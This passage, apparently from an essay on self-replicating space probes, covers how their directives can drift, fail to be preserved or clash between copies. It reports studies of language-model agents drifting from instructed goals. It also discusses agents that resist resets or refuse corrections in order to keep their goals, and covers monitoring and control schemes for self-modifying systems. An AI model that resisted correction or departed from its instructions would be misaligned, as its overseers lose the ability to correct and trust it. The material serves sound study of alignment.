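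De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor actually has five squares. The best map matched the right-hand ends of the old and new corridors, so the goal survived. It matched the new middle square with each of the two old middle squares at a probability of about one half. If the goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the new middle square would therefore have scored about 0.5, a partial success that the agent's builders never considered.

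De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even with the corridor, the search settled on several different solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs. Two probes with the same directive could therefore interpret it differently if their searches settled on different solutions. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He leaves open what to do when they change, as they would if a parent gave its offspring better instruments.

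### A lake that might be alive

Suppose the directive is "leave living worlds untouched", and the builders defined a living thing as a cell that uses carbon chemistry in water and reproduces. A probe arrives at a moon with lakes of methane. Thin films on the lakes take up material, grow and split, and each half keeps some of the original's patterns. The films contain no cells or water, and each takes thousands of years to split.

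By the builders' definition, the moon is lifeless and the probe is allowed to dig. But the probe might have learned enough chemistry to see cells and water as features that life happens to have on one planet. It might then define life as anything that grows, copies itself and passes on its variations. Both the films and the probe itself would qualify. Once a probe had built a factory on a moon, that moon would count as a living world, and the directive would forbid the probe from mining it further.

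The probe could instead try to infer what the builders wanted to protect. If they cared about beings that can suffer, the films probably don't matter. If they wanted to preserve independent origins of life for study, the films may matter more than any bacterium. If they wanted to leave room for minds to evolve, the films' importance depends on what they could become in a billion years, which the probe can't test.

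Forethought asks how to distinguish drift from an appropriate response to new information, and offers three signs of drift. The first is that the system's conclusion plainly contradicts the original values. That doesn't settle this case, because whether there is a contradiction depends on whether the probe follows the builders' definition or their purpose. The second is that a less informed version of the system would reject the conclusion if given a fair summary. The original software might well reject digging up "films that reproduce" but accept digging up "an oily residue", and deciding which summary is fair is most of the problem. The third is that the verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. This sign is useful because the probe can test for it without knowing the right answer.

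If the tests give no clear answer, Forethought suggests choosing an option that is certainly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best. Under a prohibition, the probe would leave the moon alone, losing a site and perhaps some centuries while it looks for another. But if it treats every unfamiliar chemistry as possible life, it may never find anywhere to reproduce. A directive that sets a positive goal, such as spreading life, may offer no harmless option, because a probe that does nothing fails to carry it out.

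### What a lone probe can do about drift

Forethought proposes several remedies for drift, but they are meant for a large institution with many AI systems and plenty of computing power. A probe at a distant star has to carry or build everything the remedies require.

The simplest remedy is to reset the software to its original state. Forethought recommends frequent resets, because a system that has had little time to change is easier to test. The probe already carries the original software, so a reset takes almost no extra memory or energy. But the probe loses what it has learned. If it resets once a year and needs a month to relearn the moon, it loses about 8% of its working time. If relearning takes ten years, yearly resets prevent it from ever finishing. The probe could leave notes to read after the reset, but if it has already drifted, the notes may pass the drift on.

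Resetting a probe to its original state is most valuable when the probe starts work. Suppose each probe has a 1% chance of drifting during its working life. If offspring inherit the drift, about 79% of lineages are still free of it after 23 generations, and practically none are after 20,000. If every offspring starts from the original state, about 99% of probes in every generation stay free of drift. This depends on the parent installing the original software even if the parent has drifted. A digital signature would let the offspring verify its copy, but the parent also builds the machine that does the verifying, so a drifted parent could build one that accepts an altered copy.

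The probe could start a fresh copy of its original software to judge a difficult case, instead of resetting itself. Forethought imagines storing the goal as one or more minds that can examine a situation and reach a decision. A fresh copy has no history that could have changed its values, but it has to learn about methane chemistry before it can judge the films. On a lone probe, the system whose judgement is in doubt would have to choose what the copy reads.

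Forethought would therefore start many copies, give them different summaries with the evidence in different orders, and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. The probe can run the copies one after another on the same computer. If each needs a month to study the case, a hundred copies take a little over eight years, which is short compared with the 500 years a seed needs to grow into a factory. This would show whether the verdict depends on the briefing, but it would not give the copies a concept of life that their builders lacked.

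Supervision instead lets the working system keep its knowledge while a less exposed copy watches it. The supervisor's job is to stop catastrophic actions, so it doesn't need to know the best action in every case. In Forethought's example, researchers need approval for every insight or design from copies that have spent much less time on the subject. Forethought also hopes that supervisors could inspect a system's internal computations for changes in its goals.

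On a probe, the supervisor needs its own computer and physical control over something important, such as the power to the excavators. Otherwise the working system can ignore it. It also needs its own instruments, or it will know the moon only from the working system's reports. Even then, it may not understand methane chemistry well enough to recognise a dangerous plan, and if it studies the subject for long enough, it loses the inexperience that made it a useful check. Forethought would let a tested system be at most slightly more capable than its individual testers, so a probe can't make itself much cleverer without exceeding that limit.

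Majority voting can correct judges' errors as it does errors in stored bits. If 11 judges err independently, each 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But Forethought recommends using voting only against drift that is "effectively random". Copies of one program share blind spots, and adding more judges doesn't correct an error that all of them make.

The methane lake is such a case. If every judge learned from its builders that life needs water, they may all vote to dig, and their agreement would add almost nothing to one judge's opinion. Judges with different designs would share fewer blind spots. But the builders would have to give each design the same directive, and when the judges disagreed about the films, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or they had understood the directive differently from the start.

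### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers can study a simpler kind of drift in language models that act on written instructions. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with 20 runs per setting. Each model had one goal, either profit or low carbon emissions, and received messages favouring the other. A score of 0 meant the model behaved as it did without those messages, and 1 meant the most drift possible. When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More forceful instructions lowered the scores. In another test, the models pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. The models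 probably drifted because they continued the pattern of their earlier actions, but the evidence for this was only suggestive.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift in newer models over 30 steps of the same simulation. But several of these models drifted when they took over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Most models recovered from the inherited drift in a simulated emergency room.

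Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents 12 tasks in each of ten runs. They told GPT-5 mini to put efficiency before security, while the code contained comments in favor of security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run. Agents drifted less from instructions that agreed with values they already seemed to hold strongly.

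These results show little about probes. The models worked for only dozens of steps, chose between two opposed goals and weren't retrained as they worked. The closest parallel is a reset probe that reads its predecessor's notes and continues the predecessor's drift, as the models that took over from GPT-4o mini did.

### Wanting to preserve a goal

A probe may want to improve its offspring as well as itself, for example by giving them better software for finding ore. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any agent with a goal has a reason to preserve that goal through such changes. The agent judges a proposed change by its current goal, and a successor with a different goal would probably do less to achieve it. A faithful probe would therefore refuse to build offspring that it expected to dig up living worlds, however well they mined.

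A probe that has already drifted, say to valuing only ore, has the same reason to pass on its goal and to resist a reset. Even a faithful probe that wants to preserve the directive may not be able to tell which designs would do so.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own instructions in 54 runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the instructions all six wrote, even after more than 100 rewrites in one run. But Stroganov measured only the content of the instructions and did not measure whether the models followed them.

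### Why proof is not enough

A cautious parent probe might require a mathematical proof that its offspring will keep to the directive. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn. They called this tiling because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose the parent reasons in a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, and takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action complies with the directive. Building offspring is itself an action, so before the parent can build offspring that use the same system and follow the same rule, it has to prove that whatever they do will comply.

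A parent probe can't verify that its offspring will comply with the directive by checking their future actions one by one. They will face moons that the parent has never seen, and if they are smarter than the parent, it can't predict their choices. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the related point that an agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its models have to fit inside that world. The parent therefore needs a general argument, which seems easy to give. The offspring will take an action only if the formal theory *T* proves that it complies, and whatever *T* proves is true, so their actions will comply.

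The parent must also prove that second step in *T*, but a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 prevents this. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true", then *T* already proves *X*. So *T* can prove that its own proofs of *X* are reliable only when it can prove *X* without that assurance.

To see why, let *X* be "digging here harms nothing", and suppose the parent may assume that *X* is true if *T* proves it. Logicians can construct a sentence *S* that refers to itself and says "if *T* proves *S*, then *X* is true". The argument then runs as follows:

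1. Suppose *T* proves *S*. Then *T* can also prove that it has proved *S*, and combining the two gives a proof of *X*.
2. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *X*".
3. By assumption, *T* also proves "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true". Together with step 2, this gives "if *T* proves *S*, then *X* is true".
4. That statement is *S*, so *T* has proved *S*. By step 1, it can now prove *X*.

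The parent has proved that digging is harmless without examining the moon. If it could make the same assumption about every statement, it could prove anything, including that one equals two. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the parent can't approve offspring that reason in *T*, even exact copies of itself.

A parent probe can approve offspring that reason in a weaker formal system, meaning one that can prove less. For example, if *T*₁ consists of *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, a parent that reasons in *T*₁ can approve offspring that reason in *T*₀. Each generation then needs a weaker system than its parent's, so later probes may reject safe actions because they can't prove them safe. A probe with the weakest system in the sequence can't approve any successor.

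This decline is less damaging for probes because their mission needs only a limited number of generations. If the first probe starts 23 levels up, it can found 23 further generations, enough for the plan with three offspring per probe. The hopping plan would need 20,000 levels. But every redesign that needs a proof uses up a level, including those a probe makes to itself. A lineage that revised its software once a year for a thousand years at each of 23 stars would need 23,000 levels, which the builders would have to provide before launch.

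### Ways round the obstacle

Some researchers have looked for forms of reasoning to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about itself, and proposes two that do not.

Another approach is to reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

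The results depend on strong assumptions. One is that an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to every possible observation in a single calculation, which no real probe could do. A more realistic version has the agent choose them one at a time, but assumes that the choices never work against each other. Demski and colleagues find this assumption unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself follows almost directly from it. They say such theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice.

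*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still holds that Löb's theorem rules out fully certifying a successor and that probabilistic methods are only a partial solution. It accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses a possible alternative, which would estimate whether statements are true by weighing arguments that fall short of proof. Such a method could plausibly justify trust in its own results, but nobody yet knows in enough detail how it would work.

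A parent could also test its offspring instead of relying on proof. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof for each change with statistical evidence of improvement, and limit the total risk of error over the series of changes. Their guarantees are weaker and apply only to what the test measures.

That restriction is serious over many generations. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic check can accept every real improvement to a program and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. Adding randomness to the check doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

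A check can be reliable even if it rejects some good designs, and a parent that limits the length of its tests and the number of designs it considers can find every improvement its tests can show. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of changes that each raise the test score while lowering true performance. Suppose each parent simulates a new design for ten years. Probes built to that design might mine more carefully than their predecessors during those ten years but less carefully over the following thousand. Every parent in the lineage could approve such a design and leave its offspring less faithful than itself.

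Comparing each design with the first probe, and not just with its parent, would partly solve this problem. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems that improve themselves, measures drift this way so that small changes can't add up to a large one unnoticed. If each parent accepted a 1% departure from its own behaviour, a lineage could differ from the original by about 23% after 23 generations. If each parent compared its offspring with the original and applied the same limit, the measured departure would never exceed 1%. The comparison still wouldn't reveal differences that the test doesn't measure.

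The builders could also restrict what a probe may redesign. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting a successor reason but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean putting some of its code off limits. A probe might improve its drills and its ore maps while the software that interprets the directive stayed as the builders wrote it. The parent would then never need to approve a new version of that software. But the old software would have to rely on descriptions from programs that had changed, and a better mapping program might describe the methane films in terms that the old software couldn't interpret.

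If the design is completely fixed, the builders check it once and each probe copies it without deciding whether to trust the copy, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. But the probes can't adapt. If a moon lacks an element that the design requires, a probe can't invent a substitute. And if the builders defined life as cells in water, every probe that reaches a methane lake will start digging, even if the lake contains another kind of life.

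## How can probes that share a directive still work against each other?

Two probes can ruin each other's work even if every copy is perfect, every probe understands the directive as its builders did, and none has drifted. Their goals may refer to different things, they may have seen different parts of the galaxy, or each may judge its progress by a measure that suits only its own moon. The case for this rests on philosophy, mathematics, and a few experiments with copies of language models.

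### Goals that refer to their holder

If the first probe carries the instruction "preserve yourself", so does every descendant, but "yourself" refers to a different probe in each. Suppose two sibling probes land on a moon with enough molybdenum to repair only one of them. Each has a reason to take all of it, and to disable the other if it resists. If the instruction were "preserve the fleet", it would mean the same thing in both probes. Both would then give the metal to whichever of them is more useful to the fleet, even though the other will stop working.

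Philosophers would call "preserve yourself" agent-relative and "preserve the fleet" agent-neutral. Derek Parfit introduced the terms in 1984. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains, he called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Thomas Nagel had drawn the distinction more formally in 1970. In his scheme every reason corresponds to a principle about any person *p* and any action, and the reason is agent-relative if *p* appears in the condition. For probes, the two principles would be:

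- If an action will preserve *p*, then *p* has a reason to take it.
- If an action will preserve the fleet, then *p* has a reason to take it.

Philip Pettit's definition is the easiest to apply to a program. He calls a reason agent-relative if it can't be stated in full without a pronoun that refers back to the agent. The builders could replace every "yourself" and "your" with the probe's serial number and check whether the directive still reads the same in every copy. A checksum of the original directive wouldn't reveal a difference, because the stored words are identical and only what they refer to differs. By this test "preserve probe 1" is agent-neutral, and a hundred billion probes following it would all try to save the same probe.

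Forethought discusses this problem for copies of a human brain run as software. People's goals are partly agent-relative, so each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others. Engineers might be able to modify the copies to serve a common goal, or control them through strong institutions, but Forethought expects newly designed AI to give its makers more control over its goals. Probe designers would have that control too, but they would still have to check ordinary instructions for agent-relative wording, such as "protect your offspring" or "map your region".

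Agent-relative goals don't always set copies against each other. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011) notes that moral prohibitions are also agent-relative. Suppose Ann can stop Bob from killing two innocent people only by killing one herself. An absolute prohibition on killing forbids this, whereas an agent-neutral aim of minimising such killings would require it. Similarly, "never dig up a living world" forbids a probe to destroy one living world even to save two. All the probes can obey this rule at once, because one probe's restraint doesn't interfere with another's.

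The directive "Minimise the number of living worlds that anyone digs up" is agent-neutral, and in one respect it is more dangerous than an agent-relative one. A probe that wrongly believed its neighbours were about to dig up two living worlds might destroy one living world to stop them. The neighbours, who share its goal but know their own plans better, would see a probe destroying a living world.

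### One goal, different information

Economists have studied organisations whose members all want the same thing since the 1950s, when Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) thought researchers could analyse organisations only step by step, and began with a simple form. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different things and may have different information. Team theorists ask who should decide what, who should know what, and which decision rules then work best. Since the members' interests don't conflict, anything that goes wrong comes from what they don't know or from the rules they follow.

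Faithful probes with an agent-neutral directive are a team in this sense. The builders have to write the whole team's rules before launch, without knowing what any member will see. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) worked out how hard that is and gave coordinating several spacecraft as one example.

In this model, the world has a finite number of states. At each step, every agent makes an observation and takes an action, and the next state and the team's reward depend on all the actions together. A planner who knows the model must give each agent a rule for choosing actions from its own record of observations. The question is whether any set of rules yields at least a given total reward over a limited number of steps.

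A computer can answer this efficiently for one agent that sees the full state, but the known exact methods take exponential time if the agent sees only part of it. That agent can still summarize its record as a set of probabilities for the possible states and plan from those. Two agents with separate observations can't plan this way, because what each should do depends on what the other has seen, which it doesn't know.

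Bernstein and colleagues proved that, with two or more agents, the problem is complete for the complexity class nondeterministic exponential time. Therefore, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. If a problem of size *n* took 2^(2^*n*) steps, one of size 5 would need about four billion steps and one of size 10 about 10^308.

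Their proof turns a tiling puzzle known to be hard into a problem for two cooperating agents. Each agent sees only one of two randomly chosen squares on an enormous grid and names a tile to put there. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not both belong to one valid tiling of the grid. The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if they share a complete valid tiling in advance. They agree on the goal, and the whole difficulty comes from each agent seeing only one square.

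The result applies to finding the best rules in the worst case. Builders could settle for good rules and plan a mission in which probes seldom affect one another. In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier proposed agents that estimate how much they would lose in the long run by failing to coordinate, and avoid situations where the risk isn't worth taking. A probe built this way might fly past a star that another probe could also be heading for. It would miss some good sites, but the builders wouldn't need a rule for every possible meeting.

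### Two probes and two systems

Some meetings between probes are unavoidable, and even two identical probes can fail to coordinate when they meet. Suppose two probes have settled in neighbouring systems ten light years apart. The directive requires them to leave exactly one of the two systems untouched and to build a factory in the other. Each probe's reserves will last eight years, after which it must mine or fly on. A message between them takes at least ten years, so neither can wait to hear from the other.

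If the probes are exact copies in situations that look the same to them, and their software involves no chance, they will do the same thing. Either both mine or both leave, and the directive fails every time. Adding chance helps. If each probe independently mines with probability *p*, then exactly one mines with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is 18% when *p* is 0.9. It peaks at 50% when *p* is one half, which is the best two probes can do if they follow the same random rule.

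*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) analyses almost the same case with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The taxis earn 2 if they take different groups and 1 if they both go to the same group. The best rule they can share is again for each to flip a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average.

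Neither taxi can improve on this alone. When one taxi tosses a fair coin, the average is 1.5 whatever the other does. Emmons and colleagues proved more generally that when identical agents share a rule and a payoff, and no small change to the shared rule would help, no agent can help by changing its own rule alone. Two agents that change in opposite directions can do better, though. If one probe mines with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, they succeed 52% of the time, and with 0.9 and 0.1 they succeed 82%. A difference between copies, which earlier sections treated as damage, would be useful here.

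The builders can get different behaviour from identical software by writing one rule that depends on where the probe is, for example "of two neighbouring systems, spare the one with the lower catalogue number". If the neighbours are systems 4,102 and 4,377, the probe in 4,102 leaves and the probe in 4,377 mines, and they succeed every time without exchanging a message. Emmons and colleagues describe this kind of planning as happening behind a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules before anyone knows which position they will occupy.

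The rule works until the probes reach a case that the builders didn't foresee. Suppose both systems are brown dwarfs, too faint for the builders' telescopes, so neither has a number. Each probe's software gives the next free number to any new object it finds. Each probe finds its own brown dwarf first and its neighbour's second, so each concludes that its own system has the lower number and leaves, and nobody builds the factory. The rule was agent-neutral as long as every probe used the same catalogue, but once each probe numbered its own system first, "the lower number" referred to a different system for each of them.

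Researchers have seen copies of language models get stuck in a similar way. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested them on a classic computer science puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they deadlock and nobody can eat. When five philosophers acted at once without exchanging messages, deadlock rates ranged from 25% of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Philosophers who acted at random deadlocked in 13% of runs.

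Hasan and BusiReddyGari then told Gemini 2.5 Flash in advance to follow a rule in which even-numbered philosophers reach right first and odd-numbered ones reach left. None of the 20 runs deadlocked. Three rounds of discussion before each move also brought the deadlock rate to zero, while a single round left it at 87%. For probes ten light years apart, three rounds would take thirty years. The experiment is weak evidence about any future machine, because it used models released in 2025 with only 20 to 30 runs per setting, and some of the deadlocks were runs in which the philosophers waited too long. But it does show that the same model failed or succeeded depending on the rule it received.

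### Measures that stand in for the directive

A probe needs local objectives that it can measure this year, such as tonnes of ore secured or copies launched, because it can't work directly towards "map the galaxy". These objectives stand in for the directive, but a probe can pursue one faithfully and still do harm.

Suppose a factory that inspects every new probe launches 100 in a century, and 99 of them work. If it skips the inspections, it launches 150, but only 60 work. Skipping inspections raises the number of launches by 50% but leaves 39 fewer working probes to contribute to the map. The number of launches is a good guide to progress as long as the factory can't raise it by cutting inspections.

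Searching harder for a high score makes this worse. Suppose a probe compares a thousand plans, and each plan's score is its real contribution to the directive plus an error. If the contributions and errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, then on average half of the winning plan's lead over a typical plan is error. This is tolerable because the winner is still a good plan. The problem becomes serious when the surest way to raise the score lowers the real contribution, as with the inspections.

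In a version of the dining experiment reported in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), for example, a run in which nobody ate could still earn a high numerical reward. Anyone who looked only at the reward would have counted some of these runs as successes.

Forethought describes human motives in similar terms. People pursue goals that tended to go with reproductive success, rather than deliberately trying to have as many descendants as possible. Which goals worked best depended on people's biological and social conditions. For probes, too, the best goals would depend on conditions, which would change from star to star.

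A probe on a moon with little metal would be right to measure its progress on the shared directive by the ore it collects. Another probe may have plenty of ore but orbit a star whose flares keep breaking its machines, so it would do better to count the days between breakdowns. Suppose both can reach an old relay station that passes reports towards home. The first has reason to melt it down for metal and the second to take it apart for spares, so they compete for the relay, and neither probe's measure counts the reports it carries.

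Both probes would still drop their local objectives if they saw the damage to the map, so their values haven't drifted. But because the map won't be complete for tens of thousands of years, they have to use local objectives as a stand-in and can't tell when the stand-in has stopped working.

The measure that stands in for a directive can also be agent-relative even when the directive isn't. "Ore secured" usually means ore secured by the probe doing the counting. If two probes on one moon each take 1,000 tonnes from the other's stockpile, both can record a gain of 1,000 tonnes, although the fleet has no more ore than before. Counting the moon's total stock would remove the reason to raid, but each probe would then need reliable reports from the other.

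### What the builders can settle before launch

Agreed conventions like the catalogue rule help most with directives that require probes to work together, and add little to a prohibition that each probe can check alone. Probes making a map, for example, must cover every region, and they waste effort if two of them survey the same one. Forethought suggests that civilisations meeting after a long separation could carry identical algorithms for settling their differences. It also suggests a central source of interpretation whose rulings everyone could coordinate around, though the speed of light limits how far this coordination can reach.

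A convention should also include a default for cases it doesn't cover. As at the methane lake, the safer default is to leave, because a later probe can still build a factory but can't restore a mined system.

Ranked priorities help most with prohibitions. If "leave living worlds untouched" ranks above "secure ore", which ranks above "repair yourself", a probe that finds microbes on the only useful moon will give up the ore there. But a strict ranking can also keep a probe surveying for ever, because one more survey will nearly always slightly reduce the chance of harming something alive, and no lower priority can outweigh that reduction. A fixed threshold, like the 1% chance of life considered earlier, would let the probe move on to the next priority. Ranking also doesn't help the two neighbouring probes, because their lists are identical and don't specify which one should leave.

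The natural way to enforce a limit on a total is to divide it into fixed shares, like the fixed number of offspring in Valdes and Freitas's model. Database engineers use the same method. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes a counter that servers in different places can all subtract from. It starts at 40 and must never fall below 10, so the system divides the 30 spare units among the servers, and each can subtract on its own until its share runs out. Similarly, to limit the population to a billion probes, the builders could divide the galaxy into a thousand regions and allow a million probes in each. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) leaves open which other global rules can be handled this way.

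The difficulty is in reusing the shares of probes that have gone silent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which two AI agents, A and B, share a budget of two payments and may make one each. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives its allowance to B. B pays again, A's payment then goes through, and the team has made three payments. A parent probe could make the same mistake if it gave a silent offspring's allowance to a sibling, and the offspring restarted a thousand years later and began to reproduce.

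Zhu and Wang's solution keeps an allowance reserved until there is proof of what happened to it, however much time has passed. They also show that agents cut off from one another can all keep spending safely only if each has received an exclusive share beforehand. If probes used this method and a hundred of the thousand regions fell silent before building anything, the rest would have to leave 100 million places empty, possibly for good. Like a generation limit, the method does not protect against a probe that ignores its share.

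The builders can also give probes prohibitions and fixed targets instead of quantities to maximise. A rule such as "Never launch a probe that hasn't passed inspection" removes the gain from skipping inspections, and a target such as "Secure enough ore for fifty years, then stop" gives a probe on a rich moon no reason to raid its neighbour. This approach suits directives that are themselves prohibitions, and it can support a limit on a total if each probe can count its own share. It can't produce a map of the galaxy, because a fleet that never leaves its first moon breaks no prohibition.

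## What can be corrected when messages take years or millennia?

The builders can't foresee everything before launch, so they may want to change the directive afterwards. Any change has to travel by message, at the speed of light or slower. Sending a question to a probe ten light years away and getting an answer takes at least twenty years. Across the galaxy, the same exchange takes about 200,000 years, and between sufficiently distant galaxies the expansion of the universe makes contact impossible. The evidence here is arithmetic, standard cosmology and theorems about computer networks. The theorems concern networks on Earth, so they apply to the probes only if their assumptions also hold between stars.

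### Chasing the wave front

The wave front is the outer edge of the region the probes have reached. Suppose it moves at a constant fraction *v* of the speed of light, and home sends a correction *T* years after the first launch. By then the front is *vT* light years away. The signal gains 1 − *v* light years on it every year, so it catches the front after

*vT* / (1 − *v*) years.

For a correction sent 10,000 years after launch, the chase takes:

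| Speed of the front (fraction of light speed) | Years until the correction catches it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 90,000 |
| 0.99 | 990,000 |

If the probes travel at 0.9 of light speed, the signal has to travel 90,000 light years to catch them. From most starting points, the probes would reach the edge of the galaxy before the correction reached them.

News of a mistake also has to reach home before home can send a correction. Suppose the mistake first shows at a distance of *D* light years, perhaps because the probes find their first methane lake there. The front takes *D*/*v* years to get there and the news takes *D* years to come back, so *T* is at least *D*/*v* + *D*. The correction then catches the front at a distance of *D*(1 + *v*)/(1 − *v*). That is only 1.2 times *D* at a tenth of light speed, but 19 times *D* at nine tenths. If the first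 lake were 1,000 light years from home, a front moving at nine tenths of light speed would be 19,000 light years out before its leading probes received the instruction to leave such lakes alone.

Stops for replication make it much easier for a correction to catch up, because they reduce *v*, the net speed of the front. Suppose probes fly at 0.9 of light speed, hop 5 light years at a time, and spend 1,000 years at each star, as Freitas's probe would. Each hop takes about 1,006 years, so the front moves at only 0.005 of light speed. A correction sent after 10,000 years would catch it in about 50 years, compared with 90,000 if the probes never stopped. If the same probes hop 10,000 light years at a time, the stops hardly slow the front, and the correction takes nearly 50,000 years to reach it. Long hops mean fewer generations and fewer copying errors, but they make any mistake in the original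 directive much harder to correct.

The formula also assumes the signal travels at full light speed. Over thousands of light years a signal may be too faint to receive, so probes along the way would have to relay it. If each relay is 5 light years from the last and takes a year to check and resend the message, the message averages 0.83 of light speed and never catches a front moving at 0.9.

A correction works only if the probe is listening when the message arrives and then accepts the change. A defector may ignore the message, and a faithful probe may refuse it because it has a reason to preserve its current directive. The builders therefore have to write the original directive so that it requires probes to accept valid amendments. They can then correct a mistake that faithful probes are carrying out, but they still can't control probes that have stopped obeying.

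### Where contact ends

Contact within the galaxy, or with the other 54 galaxies in the Local Group, is slow but can continue indefinitely because gravity holds the group together. Beyond the group, the space between galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, as Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). A reply can come back only from galaxies within half that distance. Every year about three more galaxies pass out of reach, and in around 150 billion years each group will be cut off from all the others.

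The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) agrees with Ord's figure, putting the limit at a redshift of about 1.8. Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this limit. Both sources assume that the expansion will keep accelerating. Ord warns that this is not settled, and without the acceleration the limits might not exist.

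Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out what this means for a population that spreads from galaxy to galaxy at a net speed *v*. He treats the 16.6 billion light years that light can still cover, by his figures, as a budget. The outward journey to a galaxy at distance *R* uses up *R*/*v* of it, and each message between that galaxy and home uses up another *R*. The share of the final volume that can exchange at least *n* messages with home is therefore

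1 / (1 + *vn*)³.

A report home is one message, and an answer makes two.

| Speed of expansion (fraction of light speed) | Share that can report home | Share that can report and get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 58% |
| 0.26 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 5% |

These are upper limits, because they assume that each colony reports as soon as it arrives. Nearby galaxies could exchange many more messages. NGC 300, which Olson gives as the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, could exchange about 2,770 with the Milky Way before cosmic expansion ended contact. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, the figure is about 70.

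Home can send corrections to more galaxies than it can receive reports from. A front moving at 0.9 of light speed would eventually cover nine tenths of Olson's budget, so a correction sent at light speed could still reach every probe if it left before more than a tenth of the budget was used up. That gives home about 1.8 billion years to send it. But home would never learn whether anything had gone wrong in most of those galaxies, so it would have to correct mistakes found in nearer ones without knowing whether those were the mistakes that mattered. If the directive is to send a map home, galaxies that can't report add nothing to the map.

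### Agreeing when some members are faulty

Probes far from home could try to correct mistakes among themselves, but first they would have to agree on the correction. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some are traitors. A commander sends an order to the rest, and all the loyal generals must obey the same order. If the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

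Three probes can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be faulty. Suppose probe A orders B and C either to mine or to leave. B receives "mine" from A, but C reports that A told it to leave. Either C's report is false or A sent different orders. If C's report is false, C is the faulty probe and B must follow A's order to mine. Since B can't distinguish the two cases, it has to mine in both. By the same reasoning, C has to leave when A tells it to. If A is faulty, it can therefore make B mine while C leaves.

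With four probes, the three that receive the order can compare what they heard and take the majority, which works as long as only one of the four is faulty. In general, tolerating *f* faulty probes takes at least 3*f* + 1 probes in total. Settling for approximate agreement, such as acting within ten minutes of each other, doesn't lower this number.

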